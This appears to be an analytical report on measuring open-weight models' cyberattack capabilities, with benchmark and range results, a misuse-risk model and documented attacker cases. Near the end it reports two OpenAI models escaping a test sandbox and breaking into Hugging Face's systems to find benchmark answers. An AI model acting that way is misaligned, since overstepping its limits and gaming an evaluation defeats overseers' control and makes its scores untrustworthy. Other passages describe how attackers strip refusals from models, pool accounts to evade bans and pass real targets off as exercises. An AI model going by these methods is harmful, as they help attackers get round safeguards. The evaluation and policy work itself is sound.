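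*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) labels hazardous sentences in the training data instead of deleting them. General text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge during this training for biology, but hacking also required more than 4,000 documents on computer security. Harmless security knowledge is so similar to the dangerous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse too much.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage together. Hacking agents routinely obtain information by reading the target's source code, looking up its documentation, and running commands and observing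 the results, so they depend less on remembered facts than a model answering biology questions does.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried filtering on K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. The company's launch post on the Kimi website describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article about the post, reports that the model got better at finding and exploiting security flaws as that training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

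It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each test gave an agent the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the compiled program, with the usual defences switched on. The programs included the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs many web services. The agent succeeded if it ran code of its choice within three attempts. The table combines figures from Maier and from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

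| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, because developers rarely report how capable a model would have been without a safeguard. But the cuts had only a small effect. The new training would have raised Kimi K3's score by 57 points without them, and they removed less than 10 of those points.

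Even that reduction is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19). If the test had 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro scored only two tasks lower after the cuts, which could easily be chance. The jump from 7 tasks to 17 is much less likely to be chance.

Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks, whereas the approach that worked best in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments used models never trained on the filtered text. Moonshot's comparison does not show how much retraining would restore the lost ability. An evaluator could measure this by training the released model on security tasks and recording how long it took to reach 90.5%. If a short run were enough, the cuts would be little obstacle to a serious attacker, though they might still limit people who use the model without retraining it.

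Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), but it does not claim to have made the model harmless. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released at least three months earlier. Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, especially organisations with old software that nobody else is likely to check.

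The argument for defenders is strong, but trailing the best closed models is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe. Filters keep attackers from freely using everything a closed model can do, so publishing a slightly less capable model without filters could still give them a lot of capability they did not have before.

A better comparison is with what attackers can already download. On Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro does reasonably well by that standard, since DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher. But the standard changes with every open release. Wallace and colleagues, who relied on a similar comparison for gpt-oss, warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels of capability without any single large step. They recommend that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. On that basis, a model that can exploit four out of five recent flaws in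 widely used software would be hard to call safe.

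## Measuring what a model can do once it complies

The harm a model without safeguards could do depends on how good it is at hacking. Refusals hide some of that skill, so CAISI tests the capabilities of closed models without their filters. Every model keeps its refusal training, however, so it can still lose marks by declining a task. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) checks for this by automatically searching the record of every attempt for standard refusals.

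Refusals have only slightly lowered open-weight models' scores in recent tests, and GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's agentic tasks. These models' scores are therefore close to what an attacker with the weights could achieve immediately.

Evaluators mainly use short security challenges, exploit development tasks and cyber ranges. These tests differ in how long the agent has to work and in what earns a point.

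### Short security challenges

On short challenges, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, a model's score is the share it solves. UK AISI uses 70 of them to compare models over time. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model gets five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

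CAISI's equivalent, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. With that many tasks, the margin of error is only about three percentage points.

Short challenges become less useful as models improve, because a test cannot distinguish between two models that both solve nearly everything. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them. Harder benchmarks later showed how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at building exploits.

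### Exploit development

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so it can show where a model gets stuck. Lee and Brumley arrange its 16 flags in five stages. The benchmark has 41 tasks, each with a different V8 flaw and its patch.

| Stage | Flags | What the agent has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | 2 | Its program runs the faulty code |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | The flawed version misbehaves and the patched version does not |
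| Limited control | 4 | It can read and change memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that contains damage |
| Wider control | 5 | It can locate, read and change memory outside the sandbox |
| Taking over | 2 | It can redirect the program and run code of its choice |

A program checks every flag, with no language model as judge. To test whether an exploit can read protected memory, for example, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it. The exploit must pass three rounds with different random numbers, so an agent cannot earn the flag by guessing or reusing an old answer.

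CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures. The patch shows where the faulty code is, so a model can earn the first two flags mostly by reading. If all 16 flags are available for every flaw, a model that earns only those two each time scores 12.5%, and one that triggers every flaw but never gains any control scores 31%. A score of about a third therefore doesn't mean that the model can exploit a third of the flaws.

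Lee and Brumley tested nine models in May 2026. All nine reached the faulty code on nearly every task, but few got much further. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. None of the eight public models did so in the main test. GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, triggered 13 flaws and gained limited control on three.

### Cyber ranges

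An exploit is one part of an attack, and cyber ranges test whether an agent can link many parts together. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step path from the attacker's first foothold to data theft. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Each model usually gets ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Evaluators report the average number of steps completed and how often the model completed them all. The steps take unequal amounts of work, as the technology news site TechInformed points out. Later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

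A range also doesn't show why a model stopped. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The reason matters for predicting what happens next, because better agent software could help a model keep track of a plan but would do less to make up for a missing skill.

### Combining the tests

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks using *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then adjusts both sets of scores to best fit the observed results. Solving a task that few models solve is evidence of high ability. The method can also compare models that were given different tests, if the tests overlap enough.

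If a model has ability *A* and a task has difficulty *D*, the probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *A*) / 400))

The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are then 10^((*A* − *D*) / 400), so every extra 400 points of ability multiply the odds by ten. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has even odds, or a 50% chance of success. A model with 400 more points has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, a chance of 10/11 or about 91%. On a harder task, where the first model has a 10% chance, the second has about 53%.

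In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and V4-Pro at 800 across five subjects, including hacking. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4-Pro's. On a task that V4-Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have had about a 93% chance.

Results from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 show that how well a model compares with others on one task can be a poor predictor of how it compares on another, even within hacking. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats ability as a single quantity.

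| Model | ExploitBench (flags captured) | CTF-Archive (challenges solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on short challenges and much worse on exploit development. A single score averages these results, so it would change if CAISI added another benchmark of either kind. GLM-5.2 came last on both, so its rank depends less on which benchmarks are included.

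### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind leading closed models at hacking. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the July estimate come from different tests. On the 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

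DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a wider gap between short tasks and the range. It matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older, on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. This suggests that open-weight models have caught up faster on individual skills than on long attacks. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

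The open-weight models cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the steps where it usually fails.

Closed models can also be cheap, however. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar overall ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Both models solved 32% of CTF-Archive, although CAISI estimated V4-Pro's figure from a subset of the challenges. Much of V4-Pro's price advantage over Opus therefore reflects Opus's high price.

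### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it before the weights were published. They found it more capable than GLM-5.2 but much less capable than the best closed models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, flags captured | 24% | 32% | 76% |
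| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model ran its own code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) reports the 76% figure in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the agencies did not name the American models.

Kimi K3 earned many of the early flags but completed none of the 41 exploits, while the best closed models completed about half. That zero is more informative than the 32% figure, but it is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so it doesn't show that K3 could never complete an exploit.

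K3 also finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten attempts shows that the attack is possible, but the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

No model had finished the range until the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview then did so in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). K3 first finished about three months later, but by then the two most reliable closed models were finishing in six and seven of ten runs, so comparing first finishes understates the gap.

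CAISI's estimate of K3's overall hacking ability uses only ExploitBench, because K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the agencies could run, so CAISI gives K3 a wider margin of error than other models. But the margin can't account for K3 being unusually good or bad at kinds of hacking that ExploitBench doesn't cover, and the split results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview show that such differences can be large.

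GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also changed, from 21.4% in CAISI's report of July 8 to 24% in the joint report of July 23. Neither report explains the change. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second has a similar error, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20, so a change in how the agencies ran the benchmark is at least as plausible. The 24% is the better figure for comparing GLM-5.2 with K3 because it comes from the same report as K3's 32%.

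### Kimi K3.1 Pro on harder networks

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company network because it has no staff or security software trying to stop the intruder, and setting off an alert has no consequences. Its designers also planted a route to the goal, so the agent can always succeed if it looks hard enough. In December 2026, UK AISI reported results from three new ranges that remove some of these advantages.

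*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ranges. Doing Life has antivirus software on every machine and follows basic security guidance. Doing Life Advanced starts the attacker outside the network with no login details, and its machines are patched. Zero Energy has no planted attack route, and a security review found no known way in.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
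|---|---|---|
| Doing Life (23 steps) | Finished 3 of 10, average step 20 | Finished 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

UK AISI calls the two models comparable and K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. "Comparable" is the right word because, with ten attempts per model, their true completion rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points. Their similar average step counts make a very large difference less likely.

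Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, while K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot had released it. K3.1 Pro refused no requests, so UK AISI did not need to jailbreak it or change its weights. K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training. Moonshot had measured the effect of that removal on exploit development, which UK AISI did not test.

Each successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. Failed attempts could cost more, because an agent that never finishes may use its whole token allowance. Even several times these amounts would be small compared with the cost of hiring a skilled person for 20 hours.

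The new ranges still have no active defenders, human or automated, and nobody responds to alerts. They show that K3.1 Pro can work around antivirus software, but not whether it could evade a security team that noticed it. Zero Energy gives some reassurance about networks with no known weaknesses, but that reassurance may not last, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every run they completed.

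### How far behind are open-weight models?

Evaluators usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time from a closed model's release to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Published estimates range from two to eight months.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
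| CAISI, five subjects | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at an earlier date | 6–7 months |
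| UK AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4.5 months |

The first three rows concern the same model, so they show how much the result depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's figure deserves the least weight, because a developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well and may have trained the model on similar questions. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of the nine were not public. The remaining difference between CAISI and UK AISI could be real, because CAISI's eight-month figure also covers maths, science, software and abstract reasoning, while UK AISI tested only hacking.

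The October estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an Epoch AI index combining several hacking benchmarks. It is longer than UK AISI's December figure partly because it is about a different model. GLM-5.3 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index when Epoch AI made the comparison, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. The index also measures a wider range of skills than three simulated networks do.

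The two estimates may also measure the lag between different dates. UK AISI counts from one release to the next, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's" best open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months ago. If the index counts this way, the lag includes the time since GLM-5.3 came out in August, and a release-to-release count would be shorter.

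K3.1 Pro could reasonably be given a later date, because Moonshot released the model in October but did not publish the weights until November. An attacker who wanted the weights therefore had to wait somewhat longer than four and a half months after Mythos 5 appeared.

Open-weight models may trail by more than usual in hacking. Epoch AI found that they have lagged by an average of four months on its general index of ability since January 2026. The two Epoch AI figures come from different months and different sets of benchmarks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

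The risk from open-weight models can rise even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. UK AISI's December results suggest that the gap has broadly held since July, but closed frontier models made some of their largest gains in hacking ability during the spring, and open-weight models have now reached the level of the June frontier. UK AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027, so the lag is best read as the time defenders have to prepare.

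### Budgets and tuning

A capability score depends on how long the evaluator lets the model work. According to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, UK AISI found that performance on its ranges was still improving when models reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The scores on The Last Ones are therefore probably lower than an attacker who allows more tokens could achieve. UK AISI allowed 200 million tokens per attempt on the new ranges, which is another reason not to compare them directly with the old one.

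A larger token budget changes the lag less than it changes the scores, as long as it helps both models about equally. UK AISI checked this on its short tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

ExploitBench limits turns instead of tokens, where a turn is one round of thinking and action. Lee and Brumley argue that this is fairer, because a spending limit penalises expensive models and a time limit penalises slow services. In another exploit benchmark, which had a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. On ExploitBench, failing models often got stuck with many of their 300 turns left, so more turns alone would probably not have helped them much.

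The software around the model also affects the results. Lee and Brumley tested automatic reminders for the model to submit its work, focus on what it could still achieve, or continue if it stopped early. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained at least limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. In OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 took over the program on one flaw, which it had not managed in the main test, and the average cost per run fell from $51 to $10.

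CAISI kept the reminders on, while Lee and Brumley's main results come from runs without them, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Because the effects are mixed, using the same setup for every model is consistent but may favor some models over others.

An attacker has no reason to keep a standard software setup and can adjust it until the model performs well. UK AISI did not tune its setup for particular open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly as a result. The size of the error is hard to know without doing that tuning, but an evaluator who tuned the setup only for open-weight models would make their lag behind closed models look too short.

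Epoch AI tested an open-weight model with a larger budget. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost roughly 150 times as much as Lee and Brumley's average run with GLM 5.1, which cost $6.49.

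The Firefox result is consistent with Kimi K3's zero out of 41, because it involved a newer model and a different target from V8. But it shows that the zero was not a lasting limit on open-weight models, which could build working browser exploits within about three months.

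## What benchmark scores say about misuse in practice

A model that does badly on a safety test, or well on a hacking test, causes harm only if someone attempts an attack, the model helps, its output works against the target, and defenders fail to stop it. Refusal and jailbreak tests measure whether the model helps, and capability tests measure whether its output works. Neither kind of test measures how many people attempt attacks or how often defenders stop them.

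### From score to harm

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply:

expected successful attacks = *N* × *H* × *W* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of attackers who try, *H* is the probability that the model eventually helps, *W* is the probability that its output works, and *U* is the probability that the attack then goes unstopped.

*H* is usually higher than the compliance rate, because an attacker who meets a refusal can try again. Suppose a hosted model complies with each try with probability *c*, and after each refusal the host closes the account with probability *b*. The attacker either gets help at once or, with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*), meets a refusal, keeps the account and is back at the start. So *H* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)*H*, which gives

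*H* = *c* / (*c* + *b* − *cb*)

If the host closes one account in ten after each refusal, an attacker has a 17% chance of getting help from a model with a 2% compliance rate, and a 71% chance from one with a 20% rate.

Someone who self-hosts has no account to lose, so *b* is zero and *H* approaches 1 with enough tries. In practice, a model may refuse some requests every time, but the attacker can then alter the weights to remove the refusals. The table assumes that an unaltered model gets 200 independent tries and that half of all working attacks are not stopped.

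| System | Compliance per try | Model eventually helps | Attack succeeds if output works 30% of the time | Attack succeeds if output works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 2% | 17% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Hosted | 20% | 71% | 11% | 21% |
| Self-hosted | 2% | 98% | 15% | 29% |
| Self-hosted | 20% | Nearly 100% | 15% | 30% |

Cutting compliance from 20% to 2% prevents about three-quarters of the successful attacks that use the hosted service, but almost none of those that use the self-hosted copy. Doubling the model's skill doubles the number of successful attacks in both cases, so skill is nearly the only property of a self-hosted model that affects how many attacks succeed.

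The hosted figures probably overstate the protection that hosting provides, because attackers can get more accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that register accounts automatically and pool many of them behind one connection. With ten accounts, the 17% chance of getting help would rise to about 84%. Attackers also steal access. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners.

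### Recorded misuse

*BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the security company Acronis, illustrates both the use and the limits of refusals. It describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but resisted every prompt about finding or exploiting a flaw. Several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models also refused, with lectures on the law.

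The operator then ran models locally with their refusals removed. These models were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes. The agents even skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as out of scope. Refusals had made the attacker less capable, but the operation still broke into universities and emergency service providers and stole medical data.

That penalty depends on the attacker's hardware. The most capable open-weight models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, but a well-funded group can rent the hardware, and others can hijack it. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of breaking into organisations' cloud systems and running an open-weight model there, where no AI provider was monitoring its use.

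In another case, the attacks failed even though the model helped. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the logs of a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent ran on DeepSeek's hosted service. In a session from May 2026, the agent looked for systems with publicly known flaws and downloaded published exploits. It found a few systems running vulnerable software, but their settings blocked the exploits. The same attacker, working by hand on other flaws, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

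Unit 42 concludes that the attacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. The evidence is indirect, since the attacker barely used most of the other tools, but OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused prohibited requests and that it had disabled an account probably linked to the campaign. An evaluator could have correctly predicted from DeepSeek's weak safeguards that it would help attackers, but not whether the attacks would work.

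Attackers have done more documented damage with closed models. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations used Claude to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, took over a terabyte of data from one technology company. Oathout and colleagues cite an earlier case, from November 2025, in which Anthropic estimated that its coding tool did 80–90% of the work in a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about 30 organisations.

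Claude generally does well on tests of refusal, so these cases show that a good score does not prove that misuse is rare. They all involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and says that their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may explain the difference, but attackers also had less time to use the newer models, and Anthropic can only report the misuse it noticed.

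Many attackers use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly disrupted such groups. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes one case, in which a cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. A refusal test covers one model at a time, so it would miss a plan in which a closed model handles the innocent-looking steps and an open-weight model does the rest.

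The requests in these cases also differ from those in most tests. Anthropic argues that AI adds more risk by increasing the speed and scale of a whole operation than through exploits alone, and its cases include choosing targets, writing phishing emails and sorting stolen data. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that, in a separate study of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, 67.3% used AI to build offensive tools such as malware. Exploit benchmarks measure some of the skills involved, but almost none test whether a model can help one person manage hundreds of victims.

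### Why the record favours finding closed-model misuse

These reports do not show which models attackers use most, because misuse is much easier to see on some systems than on others. Developers of closed models can search their customers' requests, while developers of open-weight models have no record of what people do with copies they host themselves.

Suppose 100 groups of attackers use closed services and another 100 run their own models. If closed developers catch half the groups on their services, and investigators discover 2% of those that self-host, the public record will contain 50 closed-model cases and two self-hosted ones. A reader who counted cases would wrongly conclude that closed models were 25 times as popular with attackers.

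Investigators discovered the self-hosted and DeepSeek cases through circumstances they could rarely count on. Unit 42 saw the attacker's files only because the AI agent started a file server in the wrong directory and exposed them to the internet. UNC6508 ran its model on victims' systems, where investigators could look for it. A careful group using its own servers would leave much less evidence.

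Sometimes investigators can tell that an attacker used AI but not which model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals planning a mass attack with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit code contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations, so Google had high confidence that a model had helped to write it. Google does not believe the model was Gemini, but it has not named another. It worked with the software's maker to deal with the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

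The same uncertainty affects claims about Chinese groups. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, says state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The firm says DeepSeek's models are popular because they perform well and are easy to customise, but that it could not always identify which model the groups had used. The increase might also have other causes, such as new orders or more staff.

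Misuse of hosted models can also go unreported. DeepSeek could in principle have seen the requests that Unit 42 recovered, but Unit 42 reported them. Anthropic publishes detailed reports, so Claude may look more widely abused than services whose owners disclose less. Anthropic also selects its most notable cases for these reports and says they are not typical.

Logs from attackers' own computers avoid some of these problems. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco's Talos security team had collected from these computers. The attackers were using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, all of which depend on cloud services. The same method could record self-hosted use, but investigators may obtain logs mainly from careless attackers.

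### Test items, known attacks and models that recognise a test

A benchmark becomes less informative once its questions are in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers to a capability test looks more skilled than it is, and one that has learned to decline the particular requests in a refusal test looks safer than it is. This can happen by accident, because public questions spread through the code repositories, papers and discussions that developers collect for training.

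Keeping benchmark questions private helps prevent models from being trained on them. NIST says that CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek combined public benchmarks with private ones that it built with universities and other federal agencies. Questions are easier to keep private when testing open-weight models, because an evaluator can run them without sending the questions to anyone. Testing a closed service usually means showing the questions to its host, which could later train on them unless it has agreed not to keep them.

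Training a model against known attacks causes a similar problem, because its resistance may not carry over to new attacks, such as those written for CAISI's hijacking experiments. Evaluators therefore need new attacks as well as new questions.

An agent can also look for the answers during the test. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for information that would help them do better on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the process.

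If the models had found the answers, their benchmark score would not have measured the intended skill. The escape was much stronger evidence of hacking ability than a score on a set of puzzles. Evaluators need to read the record of an agent's actions as well as its final score.

The incident also shows that a model can act on information about its test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which matters if the model then behaves differently. These models were trying to improve a benchmark result, so they had evidently recognised the task as a benchmark, from its instructions or other clues. The incident does not show how often models do this, or whether it changes what they refuse.

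A model might refuse more often than it would with a real attacker if it recognises a safety test, but less often if it recognises a hacking exercise, because breaking into a simulated network hurts nobody. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing on UK AISI's simulated networks, while the models in the Acronis case refused to attack real organisations. Recognition could explain part of that contrast, but the models were different and the Taiwanese operator's purpose may have been more obvious.

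Evaluators could give a model the same technical task in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, then compare how often it refuses. If the refusal rates differed a lot, neither alone would be a good guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. Attackers could also exploit the difference by presenting a real target as an exercise.

### What the model adds to existing tools

Most capability tests measure what an attacker could do with a model, but not how much of it they could have done anyway. Anthropic uses the word *uplift* for the extra harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. In terms of success rates, the simplest version is

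added risk = success rate with the new model − success rate with the best existing alternative

A model's benchmark score alone doesn't show how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Suppose attackers using a new model succeed on 60% of a benchmark's targets. If they could already succeed on 55% with public exploit code, scanning tools and an older open-weight model, the new model adds five percentage points. If they could succeed on only 10% before, it adds 50.

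Properly measuring how much a model helps attackers in practice would require a trial in which similar people attempt the same attacks with and without it. The people without the model should have every other tool a real attacker has. The trial would also need to record time, because a model could leave the success rate unchanged and still let one person attack ten times as many targets.

The attacker in Unit 42's investigation worked both with and without the autonomous agent. The manual attacks succeeded and the agent's failed, which suggests that the agent did little to raise the success rate, but this is weak evidence because the two methods targeted different flaws. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. That seems like an overestimate for a search that probed about 40 addresses for one of the flaws, though the agent clearly saved some time.

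The right alternative to compare a model against also changes as new models appear. A model that adds no risk today because a rival is equally good might have added a great deal if released a year earlier. Low added risk from one release does not mean that the total risk is low.

### What scores are still good for

The scores are still useful despite these problems. A company choosing a model for its email assistant needs to know which of several products is hardest to hijack, not how many crimes will happen in the world, and giving them all the same tests is a sensible way to find out. Small samples and grader errors make close rankings unreliable, but they cannot explain a gap as large as the one CAISI measured between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and the American models under a common jailbreak.

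Scores are also useful for catching regressions, where a new version of a model is worse than the old one. Contamination is less of a problem here. If a model refused 95% of a fixed set of requests last month and refuses 60% now, its having seen the questions before would not easily explain the drop. The developer should investigate, using both harmless and harmful requests.

On a hosted service, refusal scores also measure behavior that affects the outcome. The operator in the Acronis case would presumably have preferred the stronger commercial models to the weak local ones. Google's evidence of pooled accounts supports this, because attackers would have less reason to pool accounts if freely available models served them equally well.

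### Who runs the tests and why

CAISI evaluates Chinese models partly because the US AI Action Plan, according to NIST, directs it to study and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The plan also directs CAISI to assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. NIST released the DeepSeek evaluation with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates".

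That mandate affects which questions get answered, even if CAISI's staff run every test fairly. A programme that concentrates on Chinese open-weight models cannot easily show whether a weakness comes from the developer, the country or open release in general. However, CAISI found GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, moderately robust to public jailbreaks, which is some evidence that politics does not determine its measurements.

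Representative Darin LaHood hoped the DeepSeek results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. The hijacking results are relevant to such a ban because attackers could hijack a government employee's agent. The jailbreak results are much less relevant, because a rule about government devices would not affect a criminal who runs DeepSeek at home.

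Private testers have interests too. Scale AI sells red-teaming, and Palo Alto Networks promotes its security products in Unit 42's report. Anthropic competes with the open-weight developers whose safeguards it criticises, while Nvidia defends open models and sells the chips that run them. These interests are a reason to look for published methods and independent replication, and to give more weight to findings that go against the tester's interest, such as Anthropic's reports of Claude's misuse.

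### Tests as a market standard

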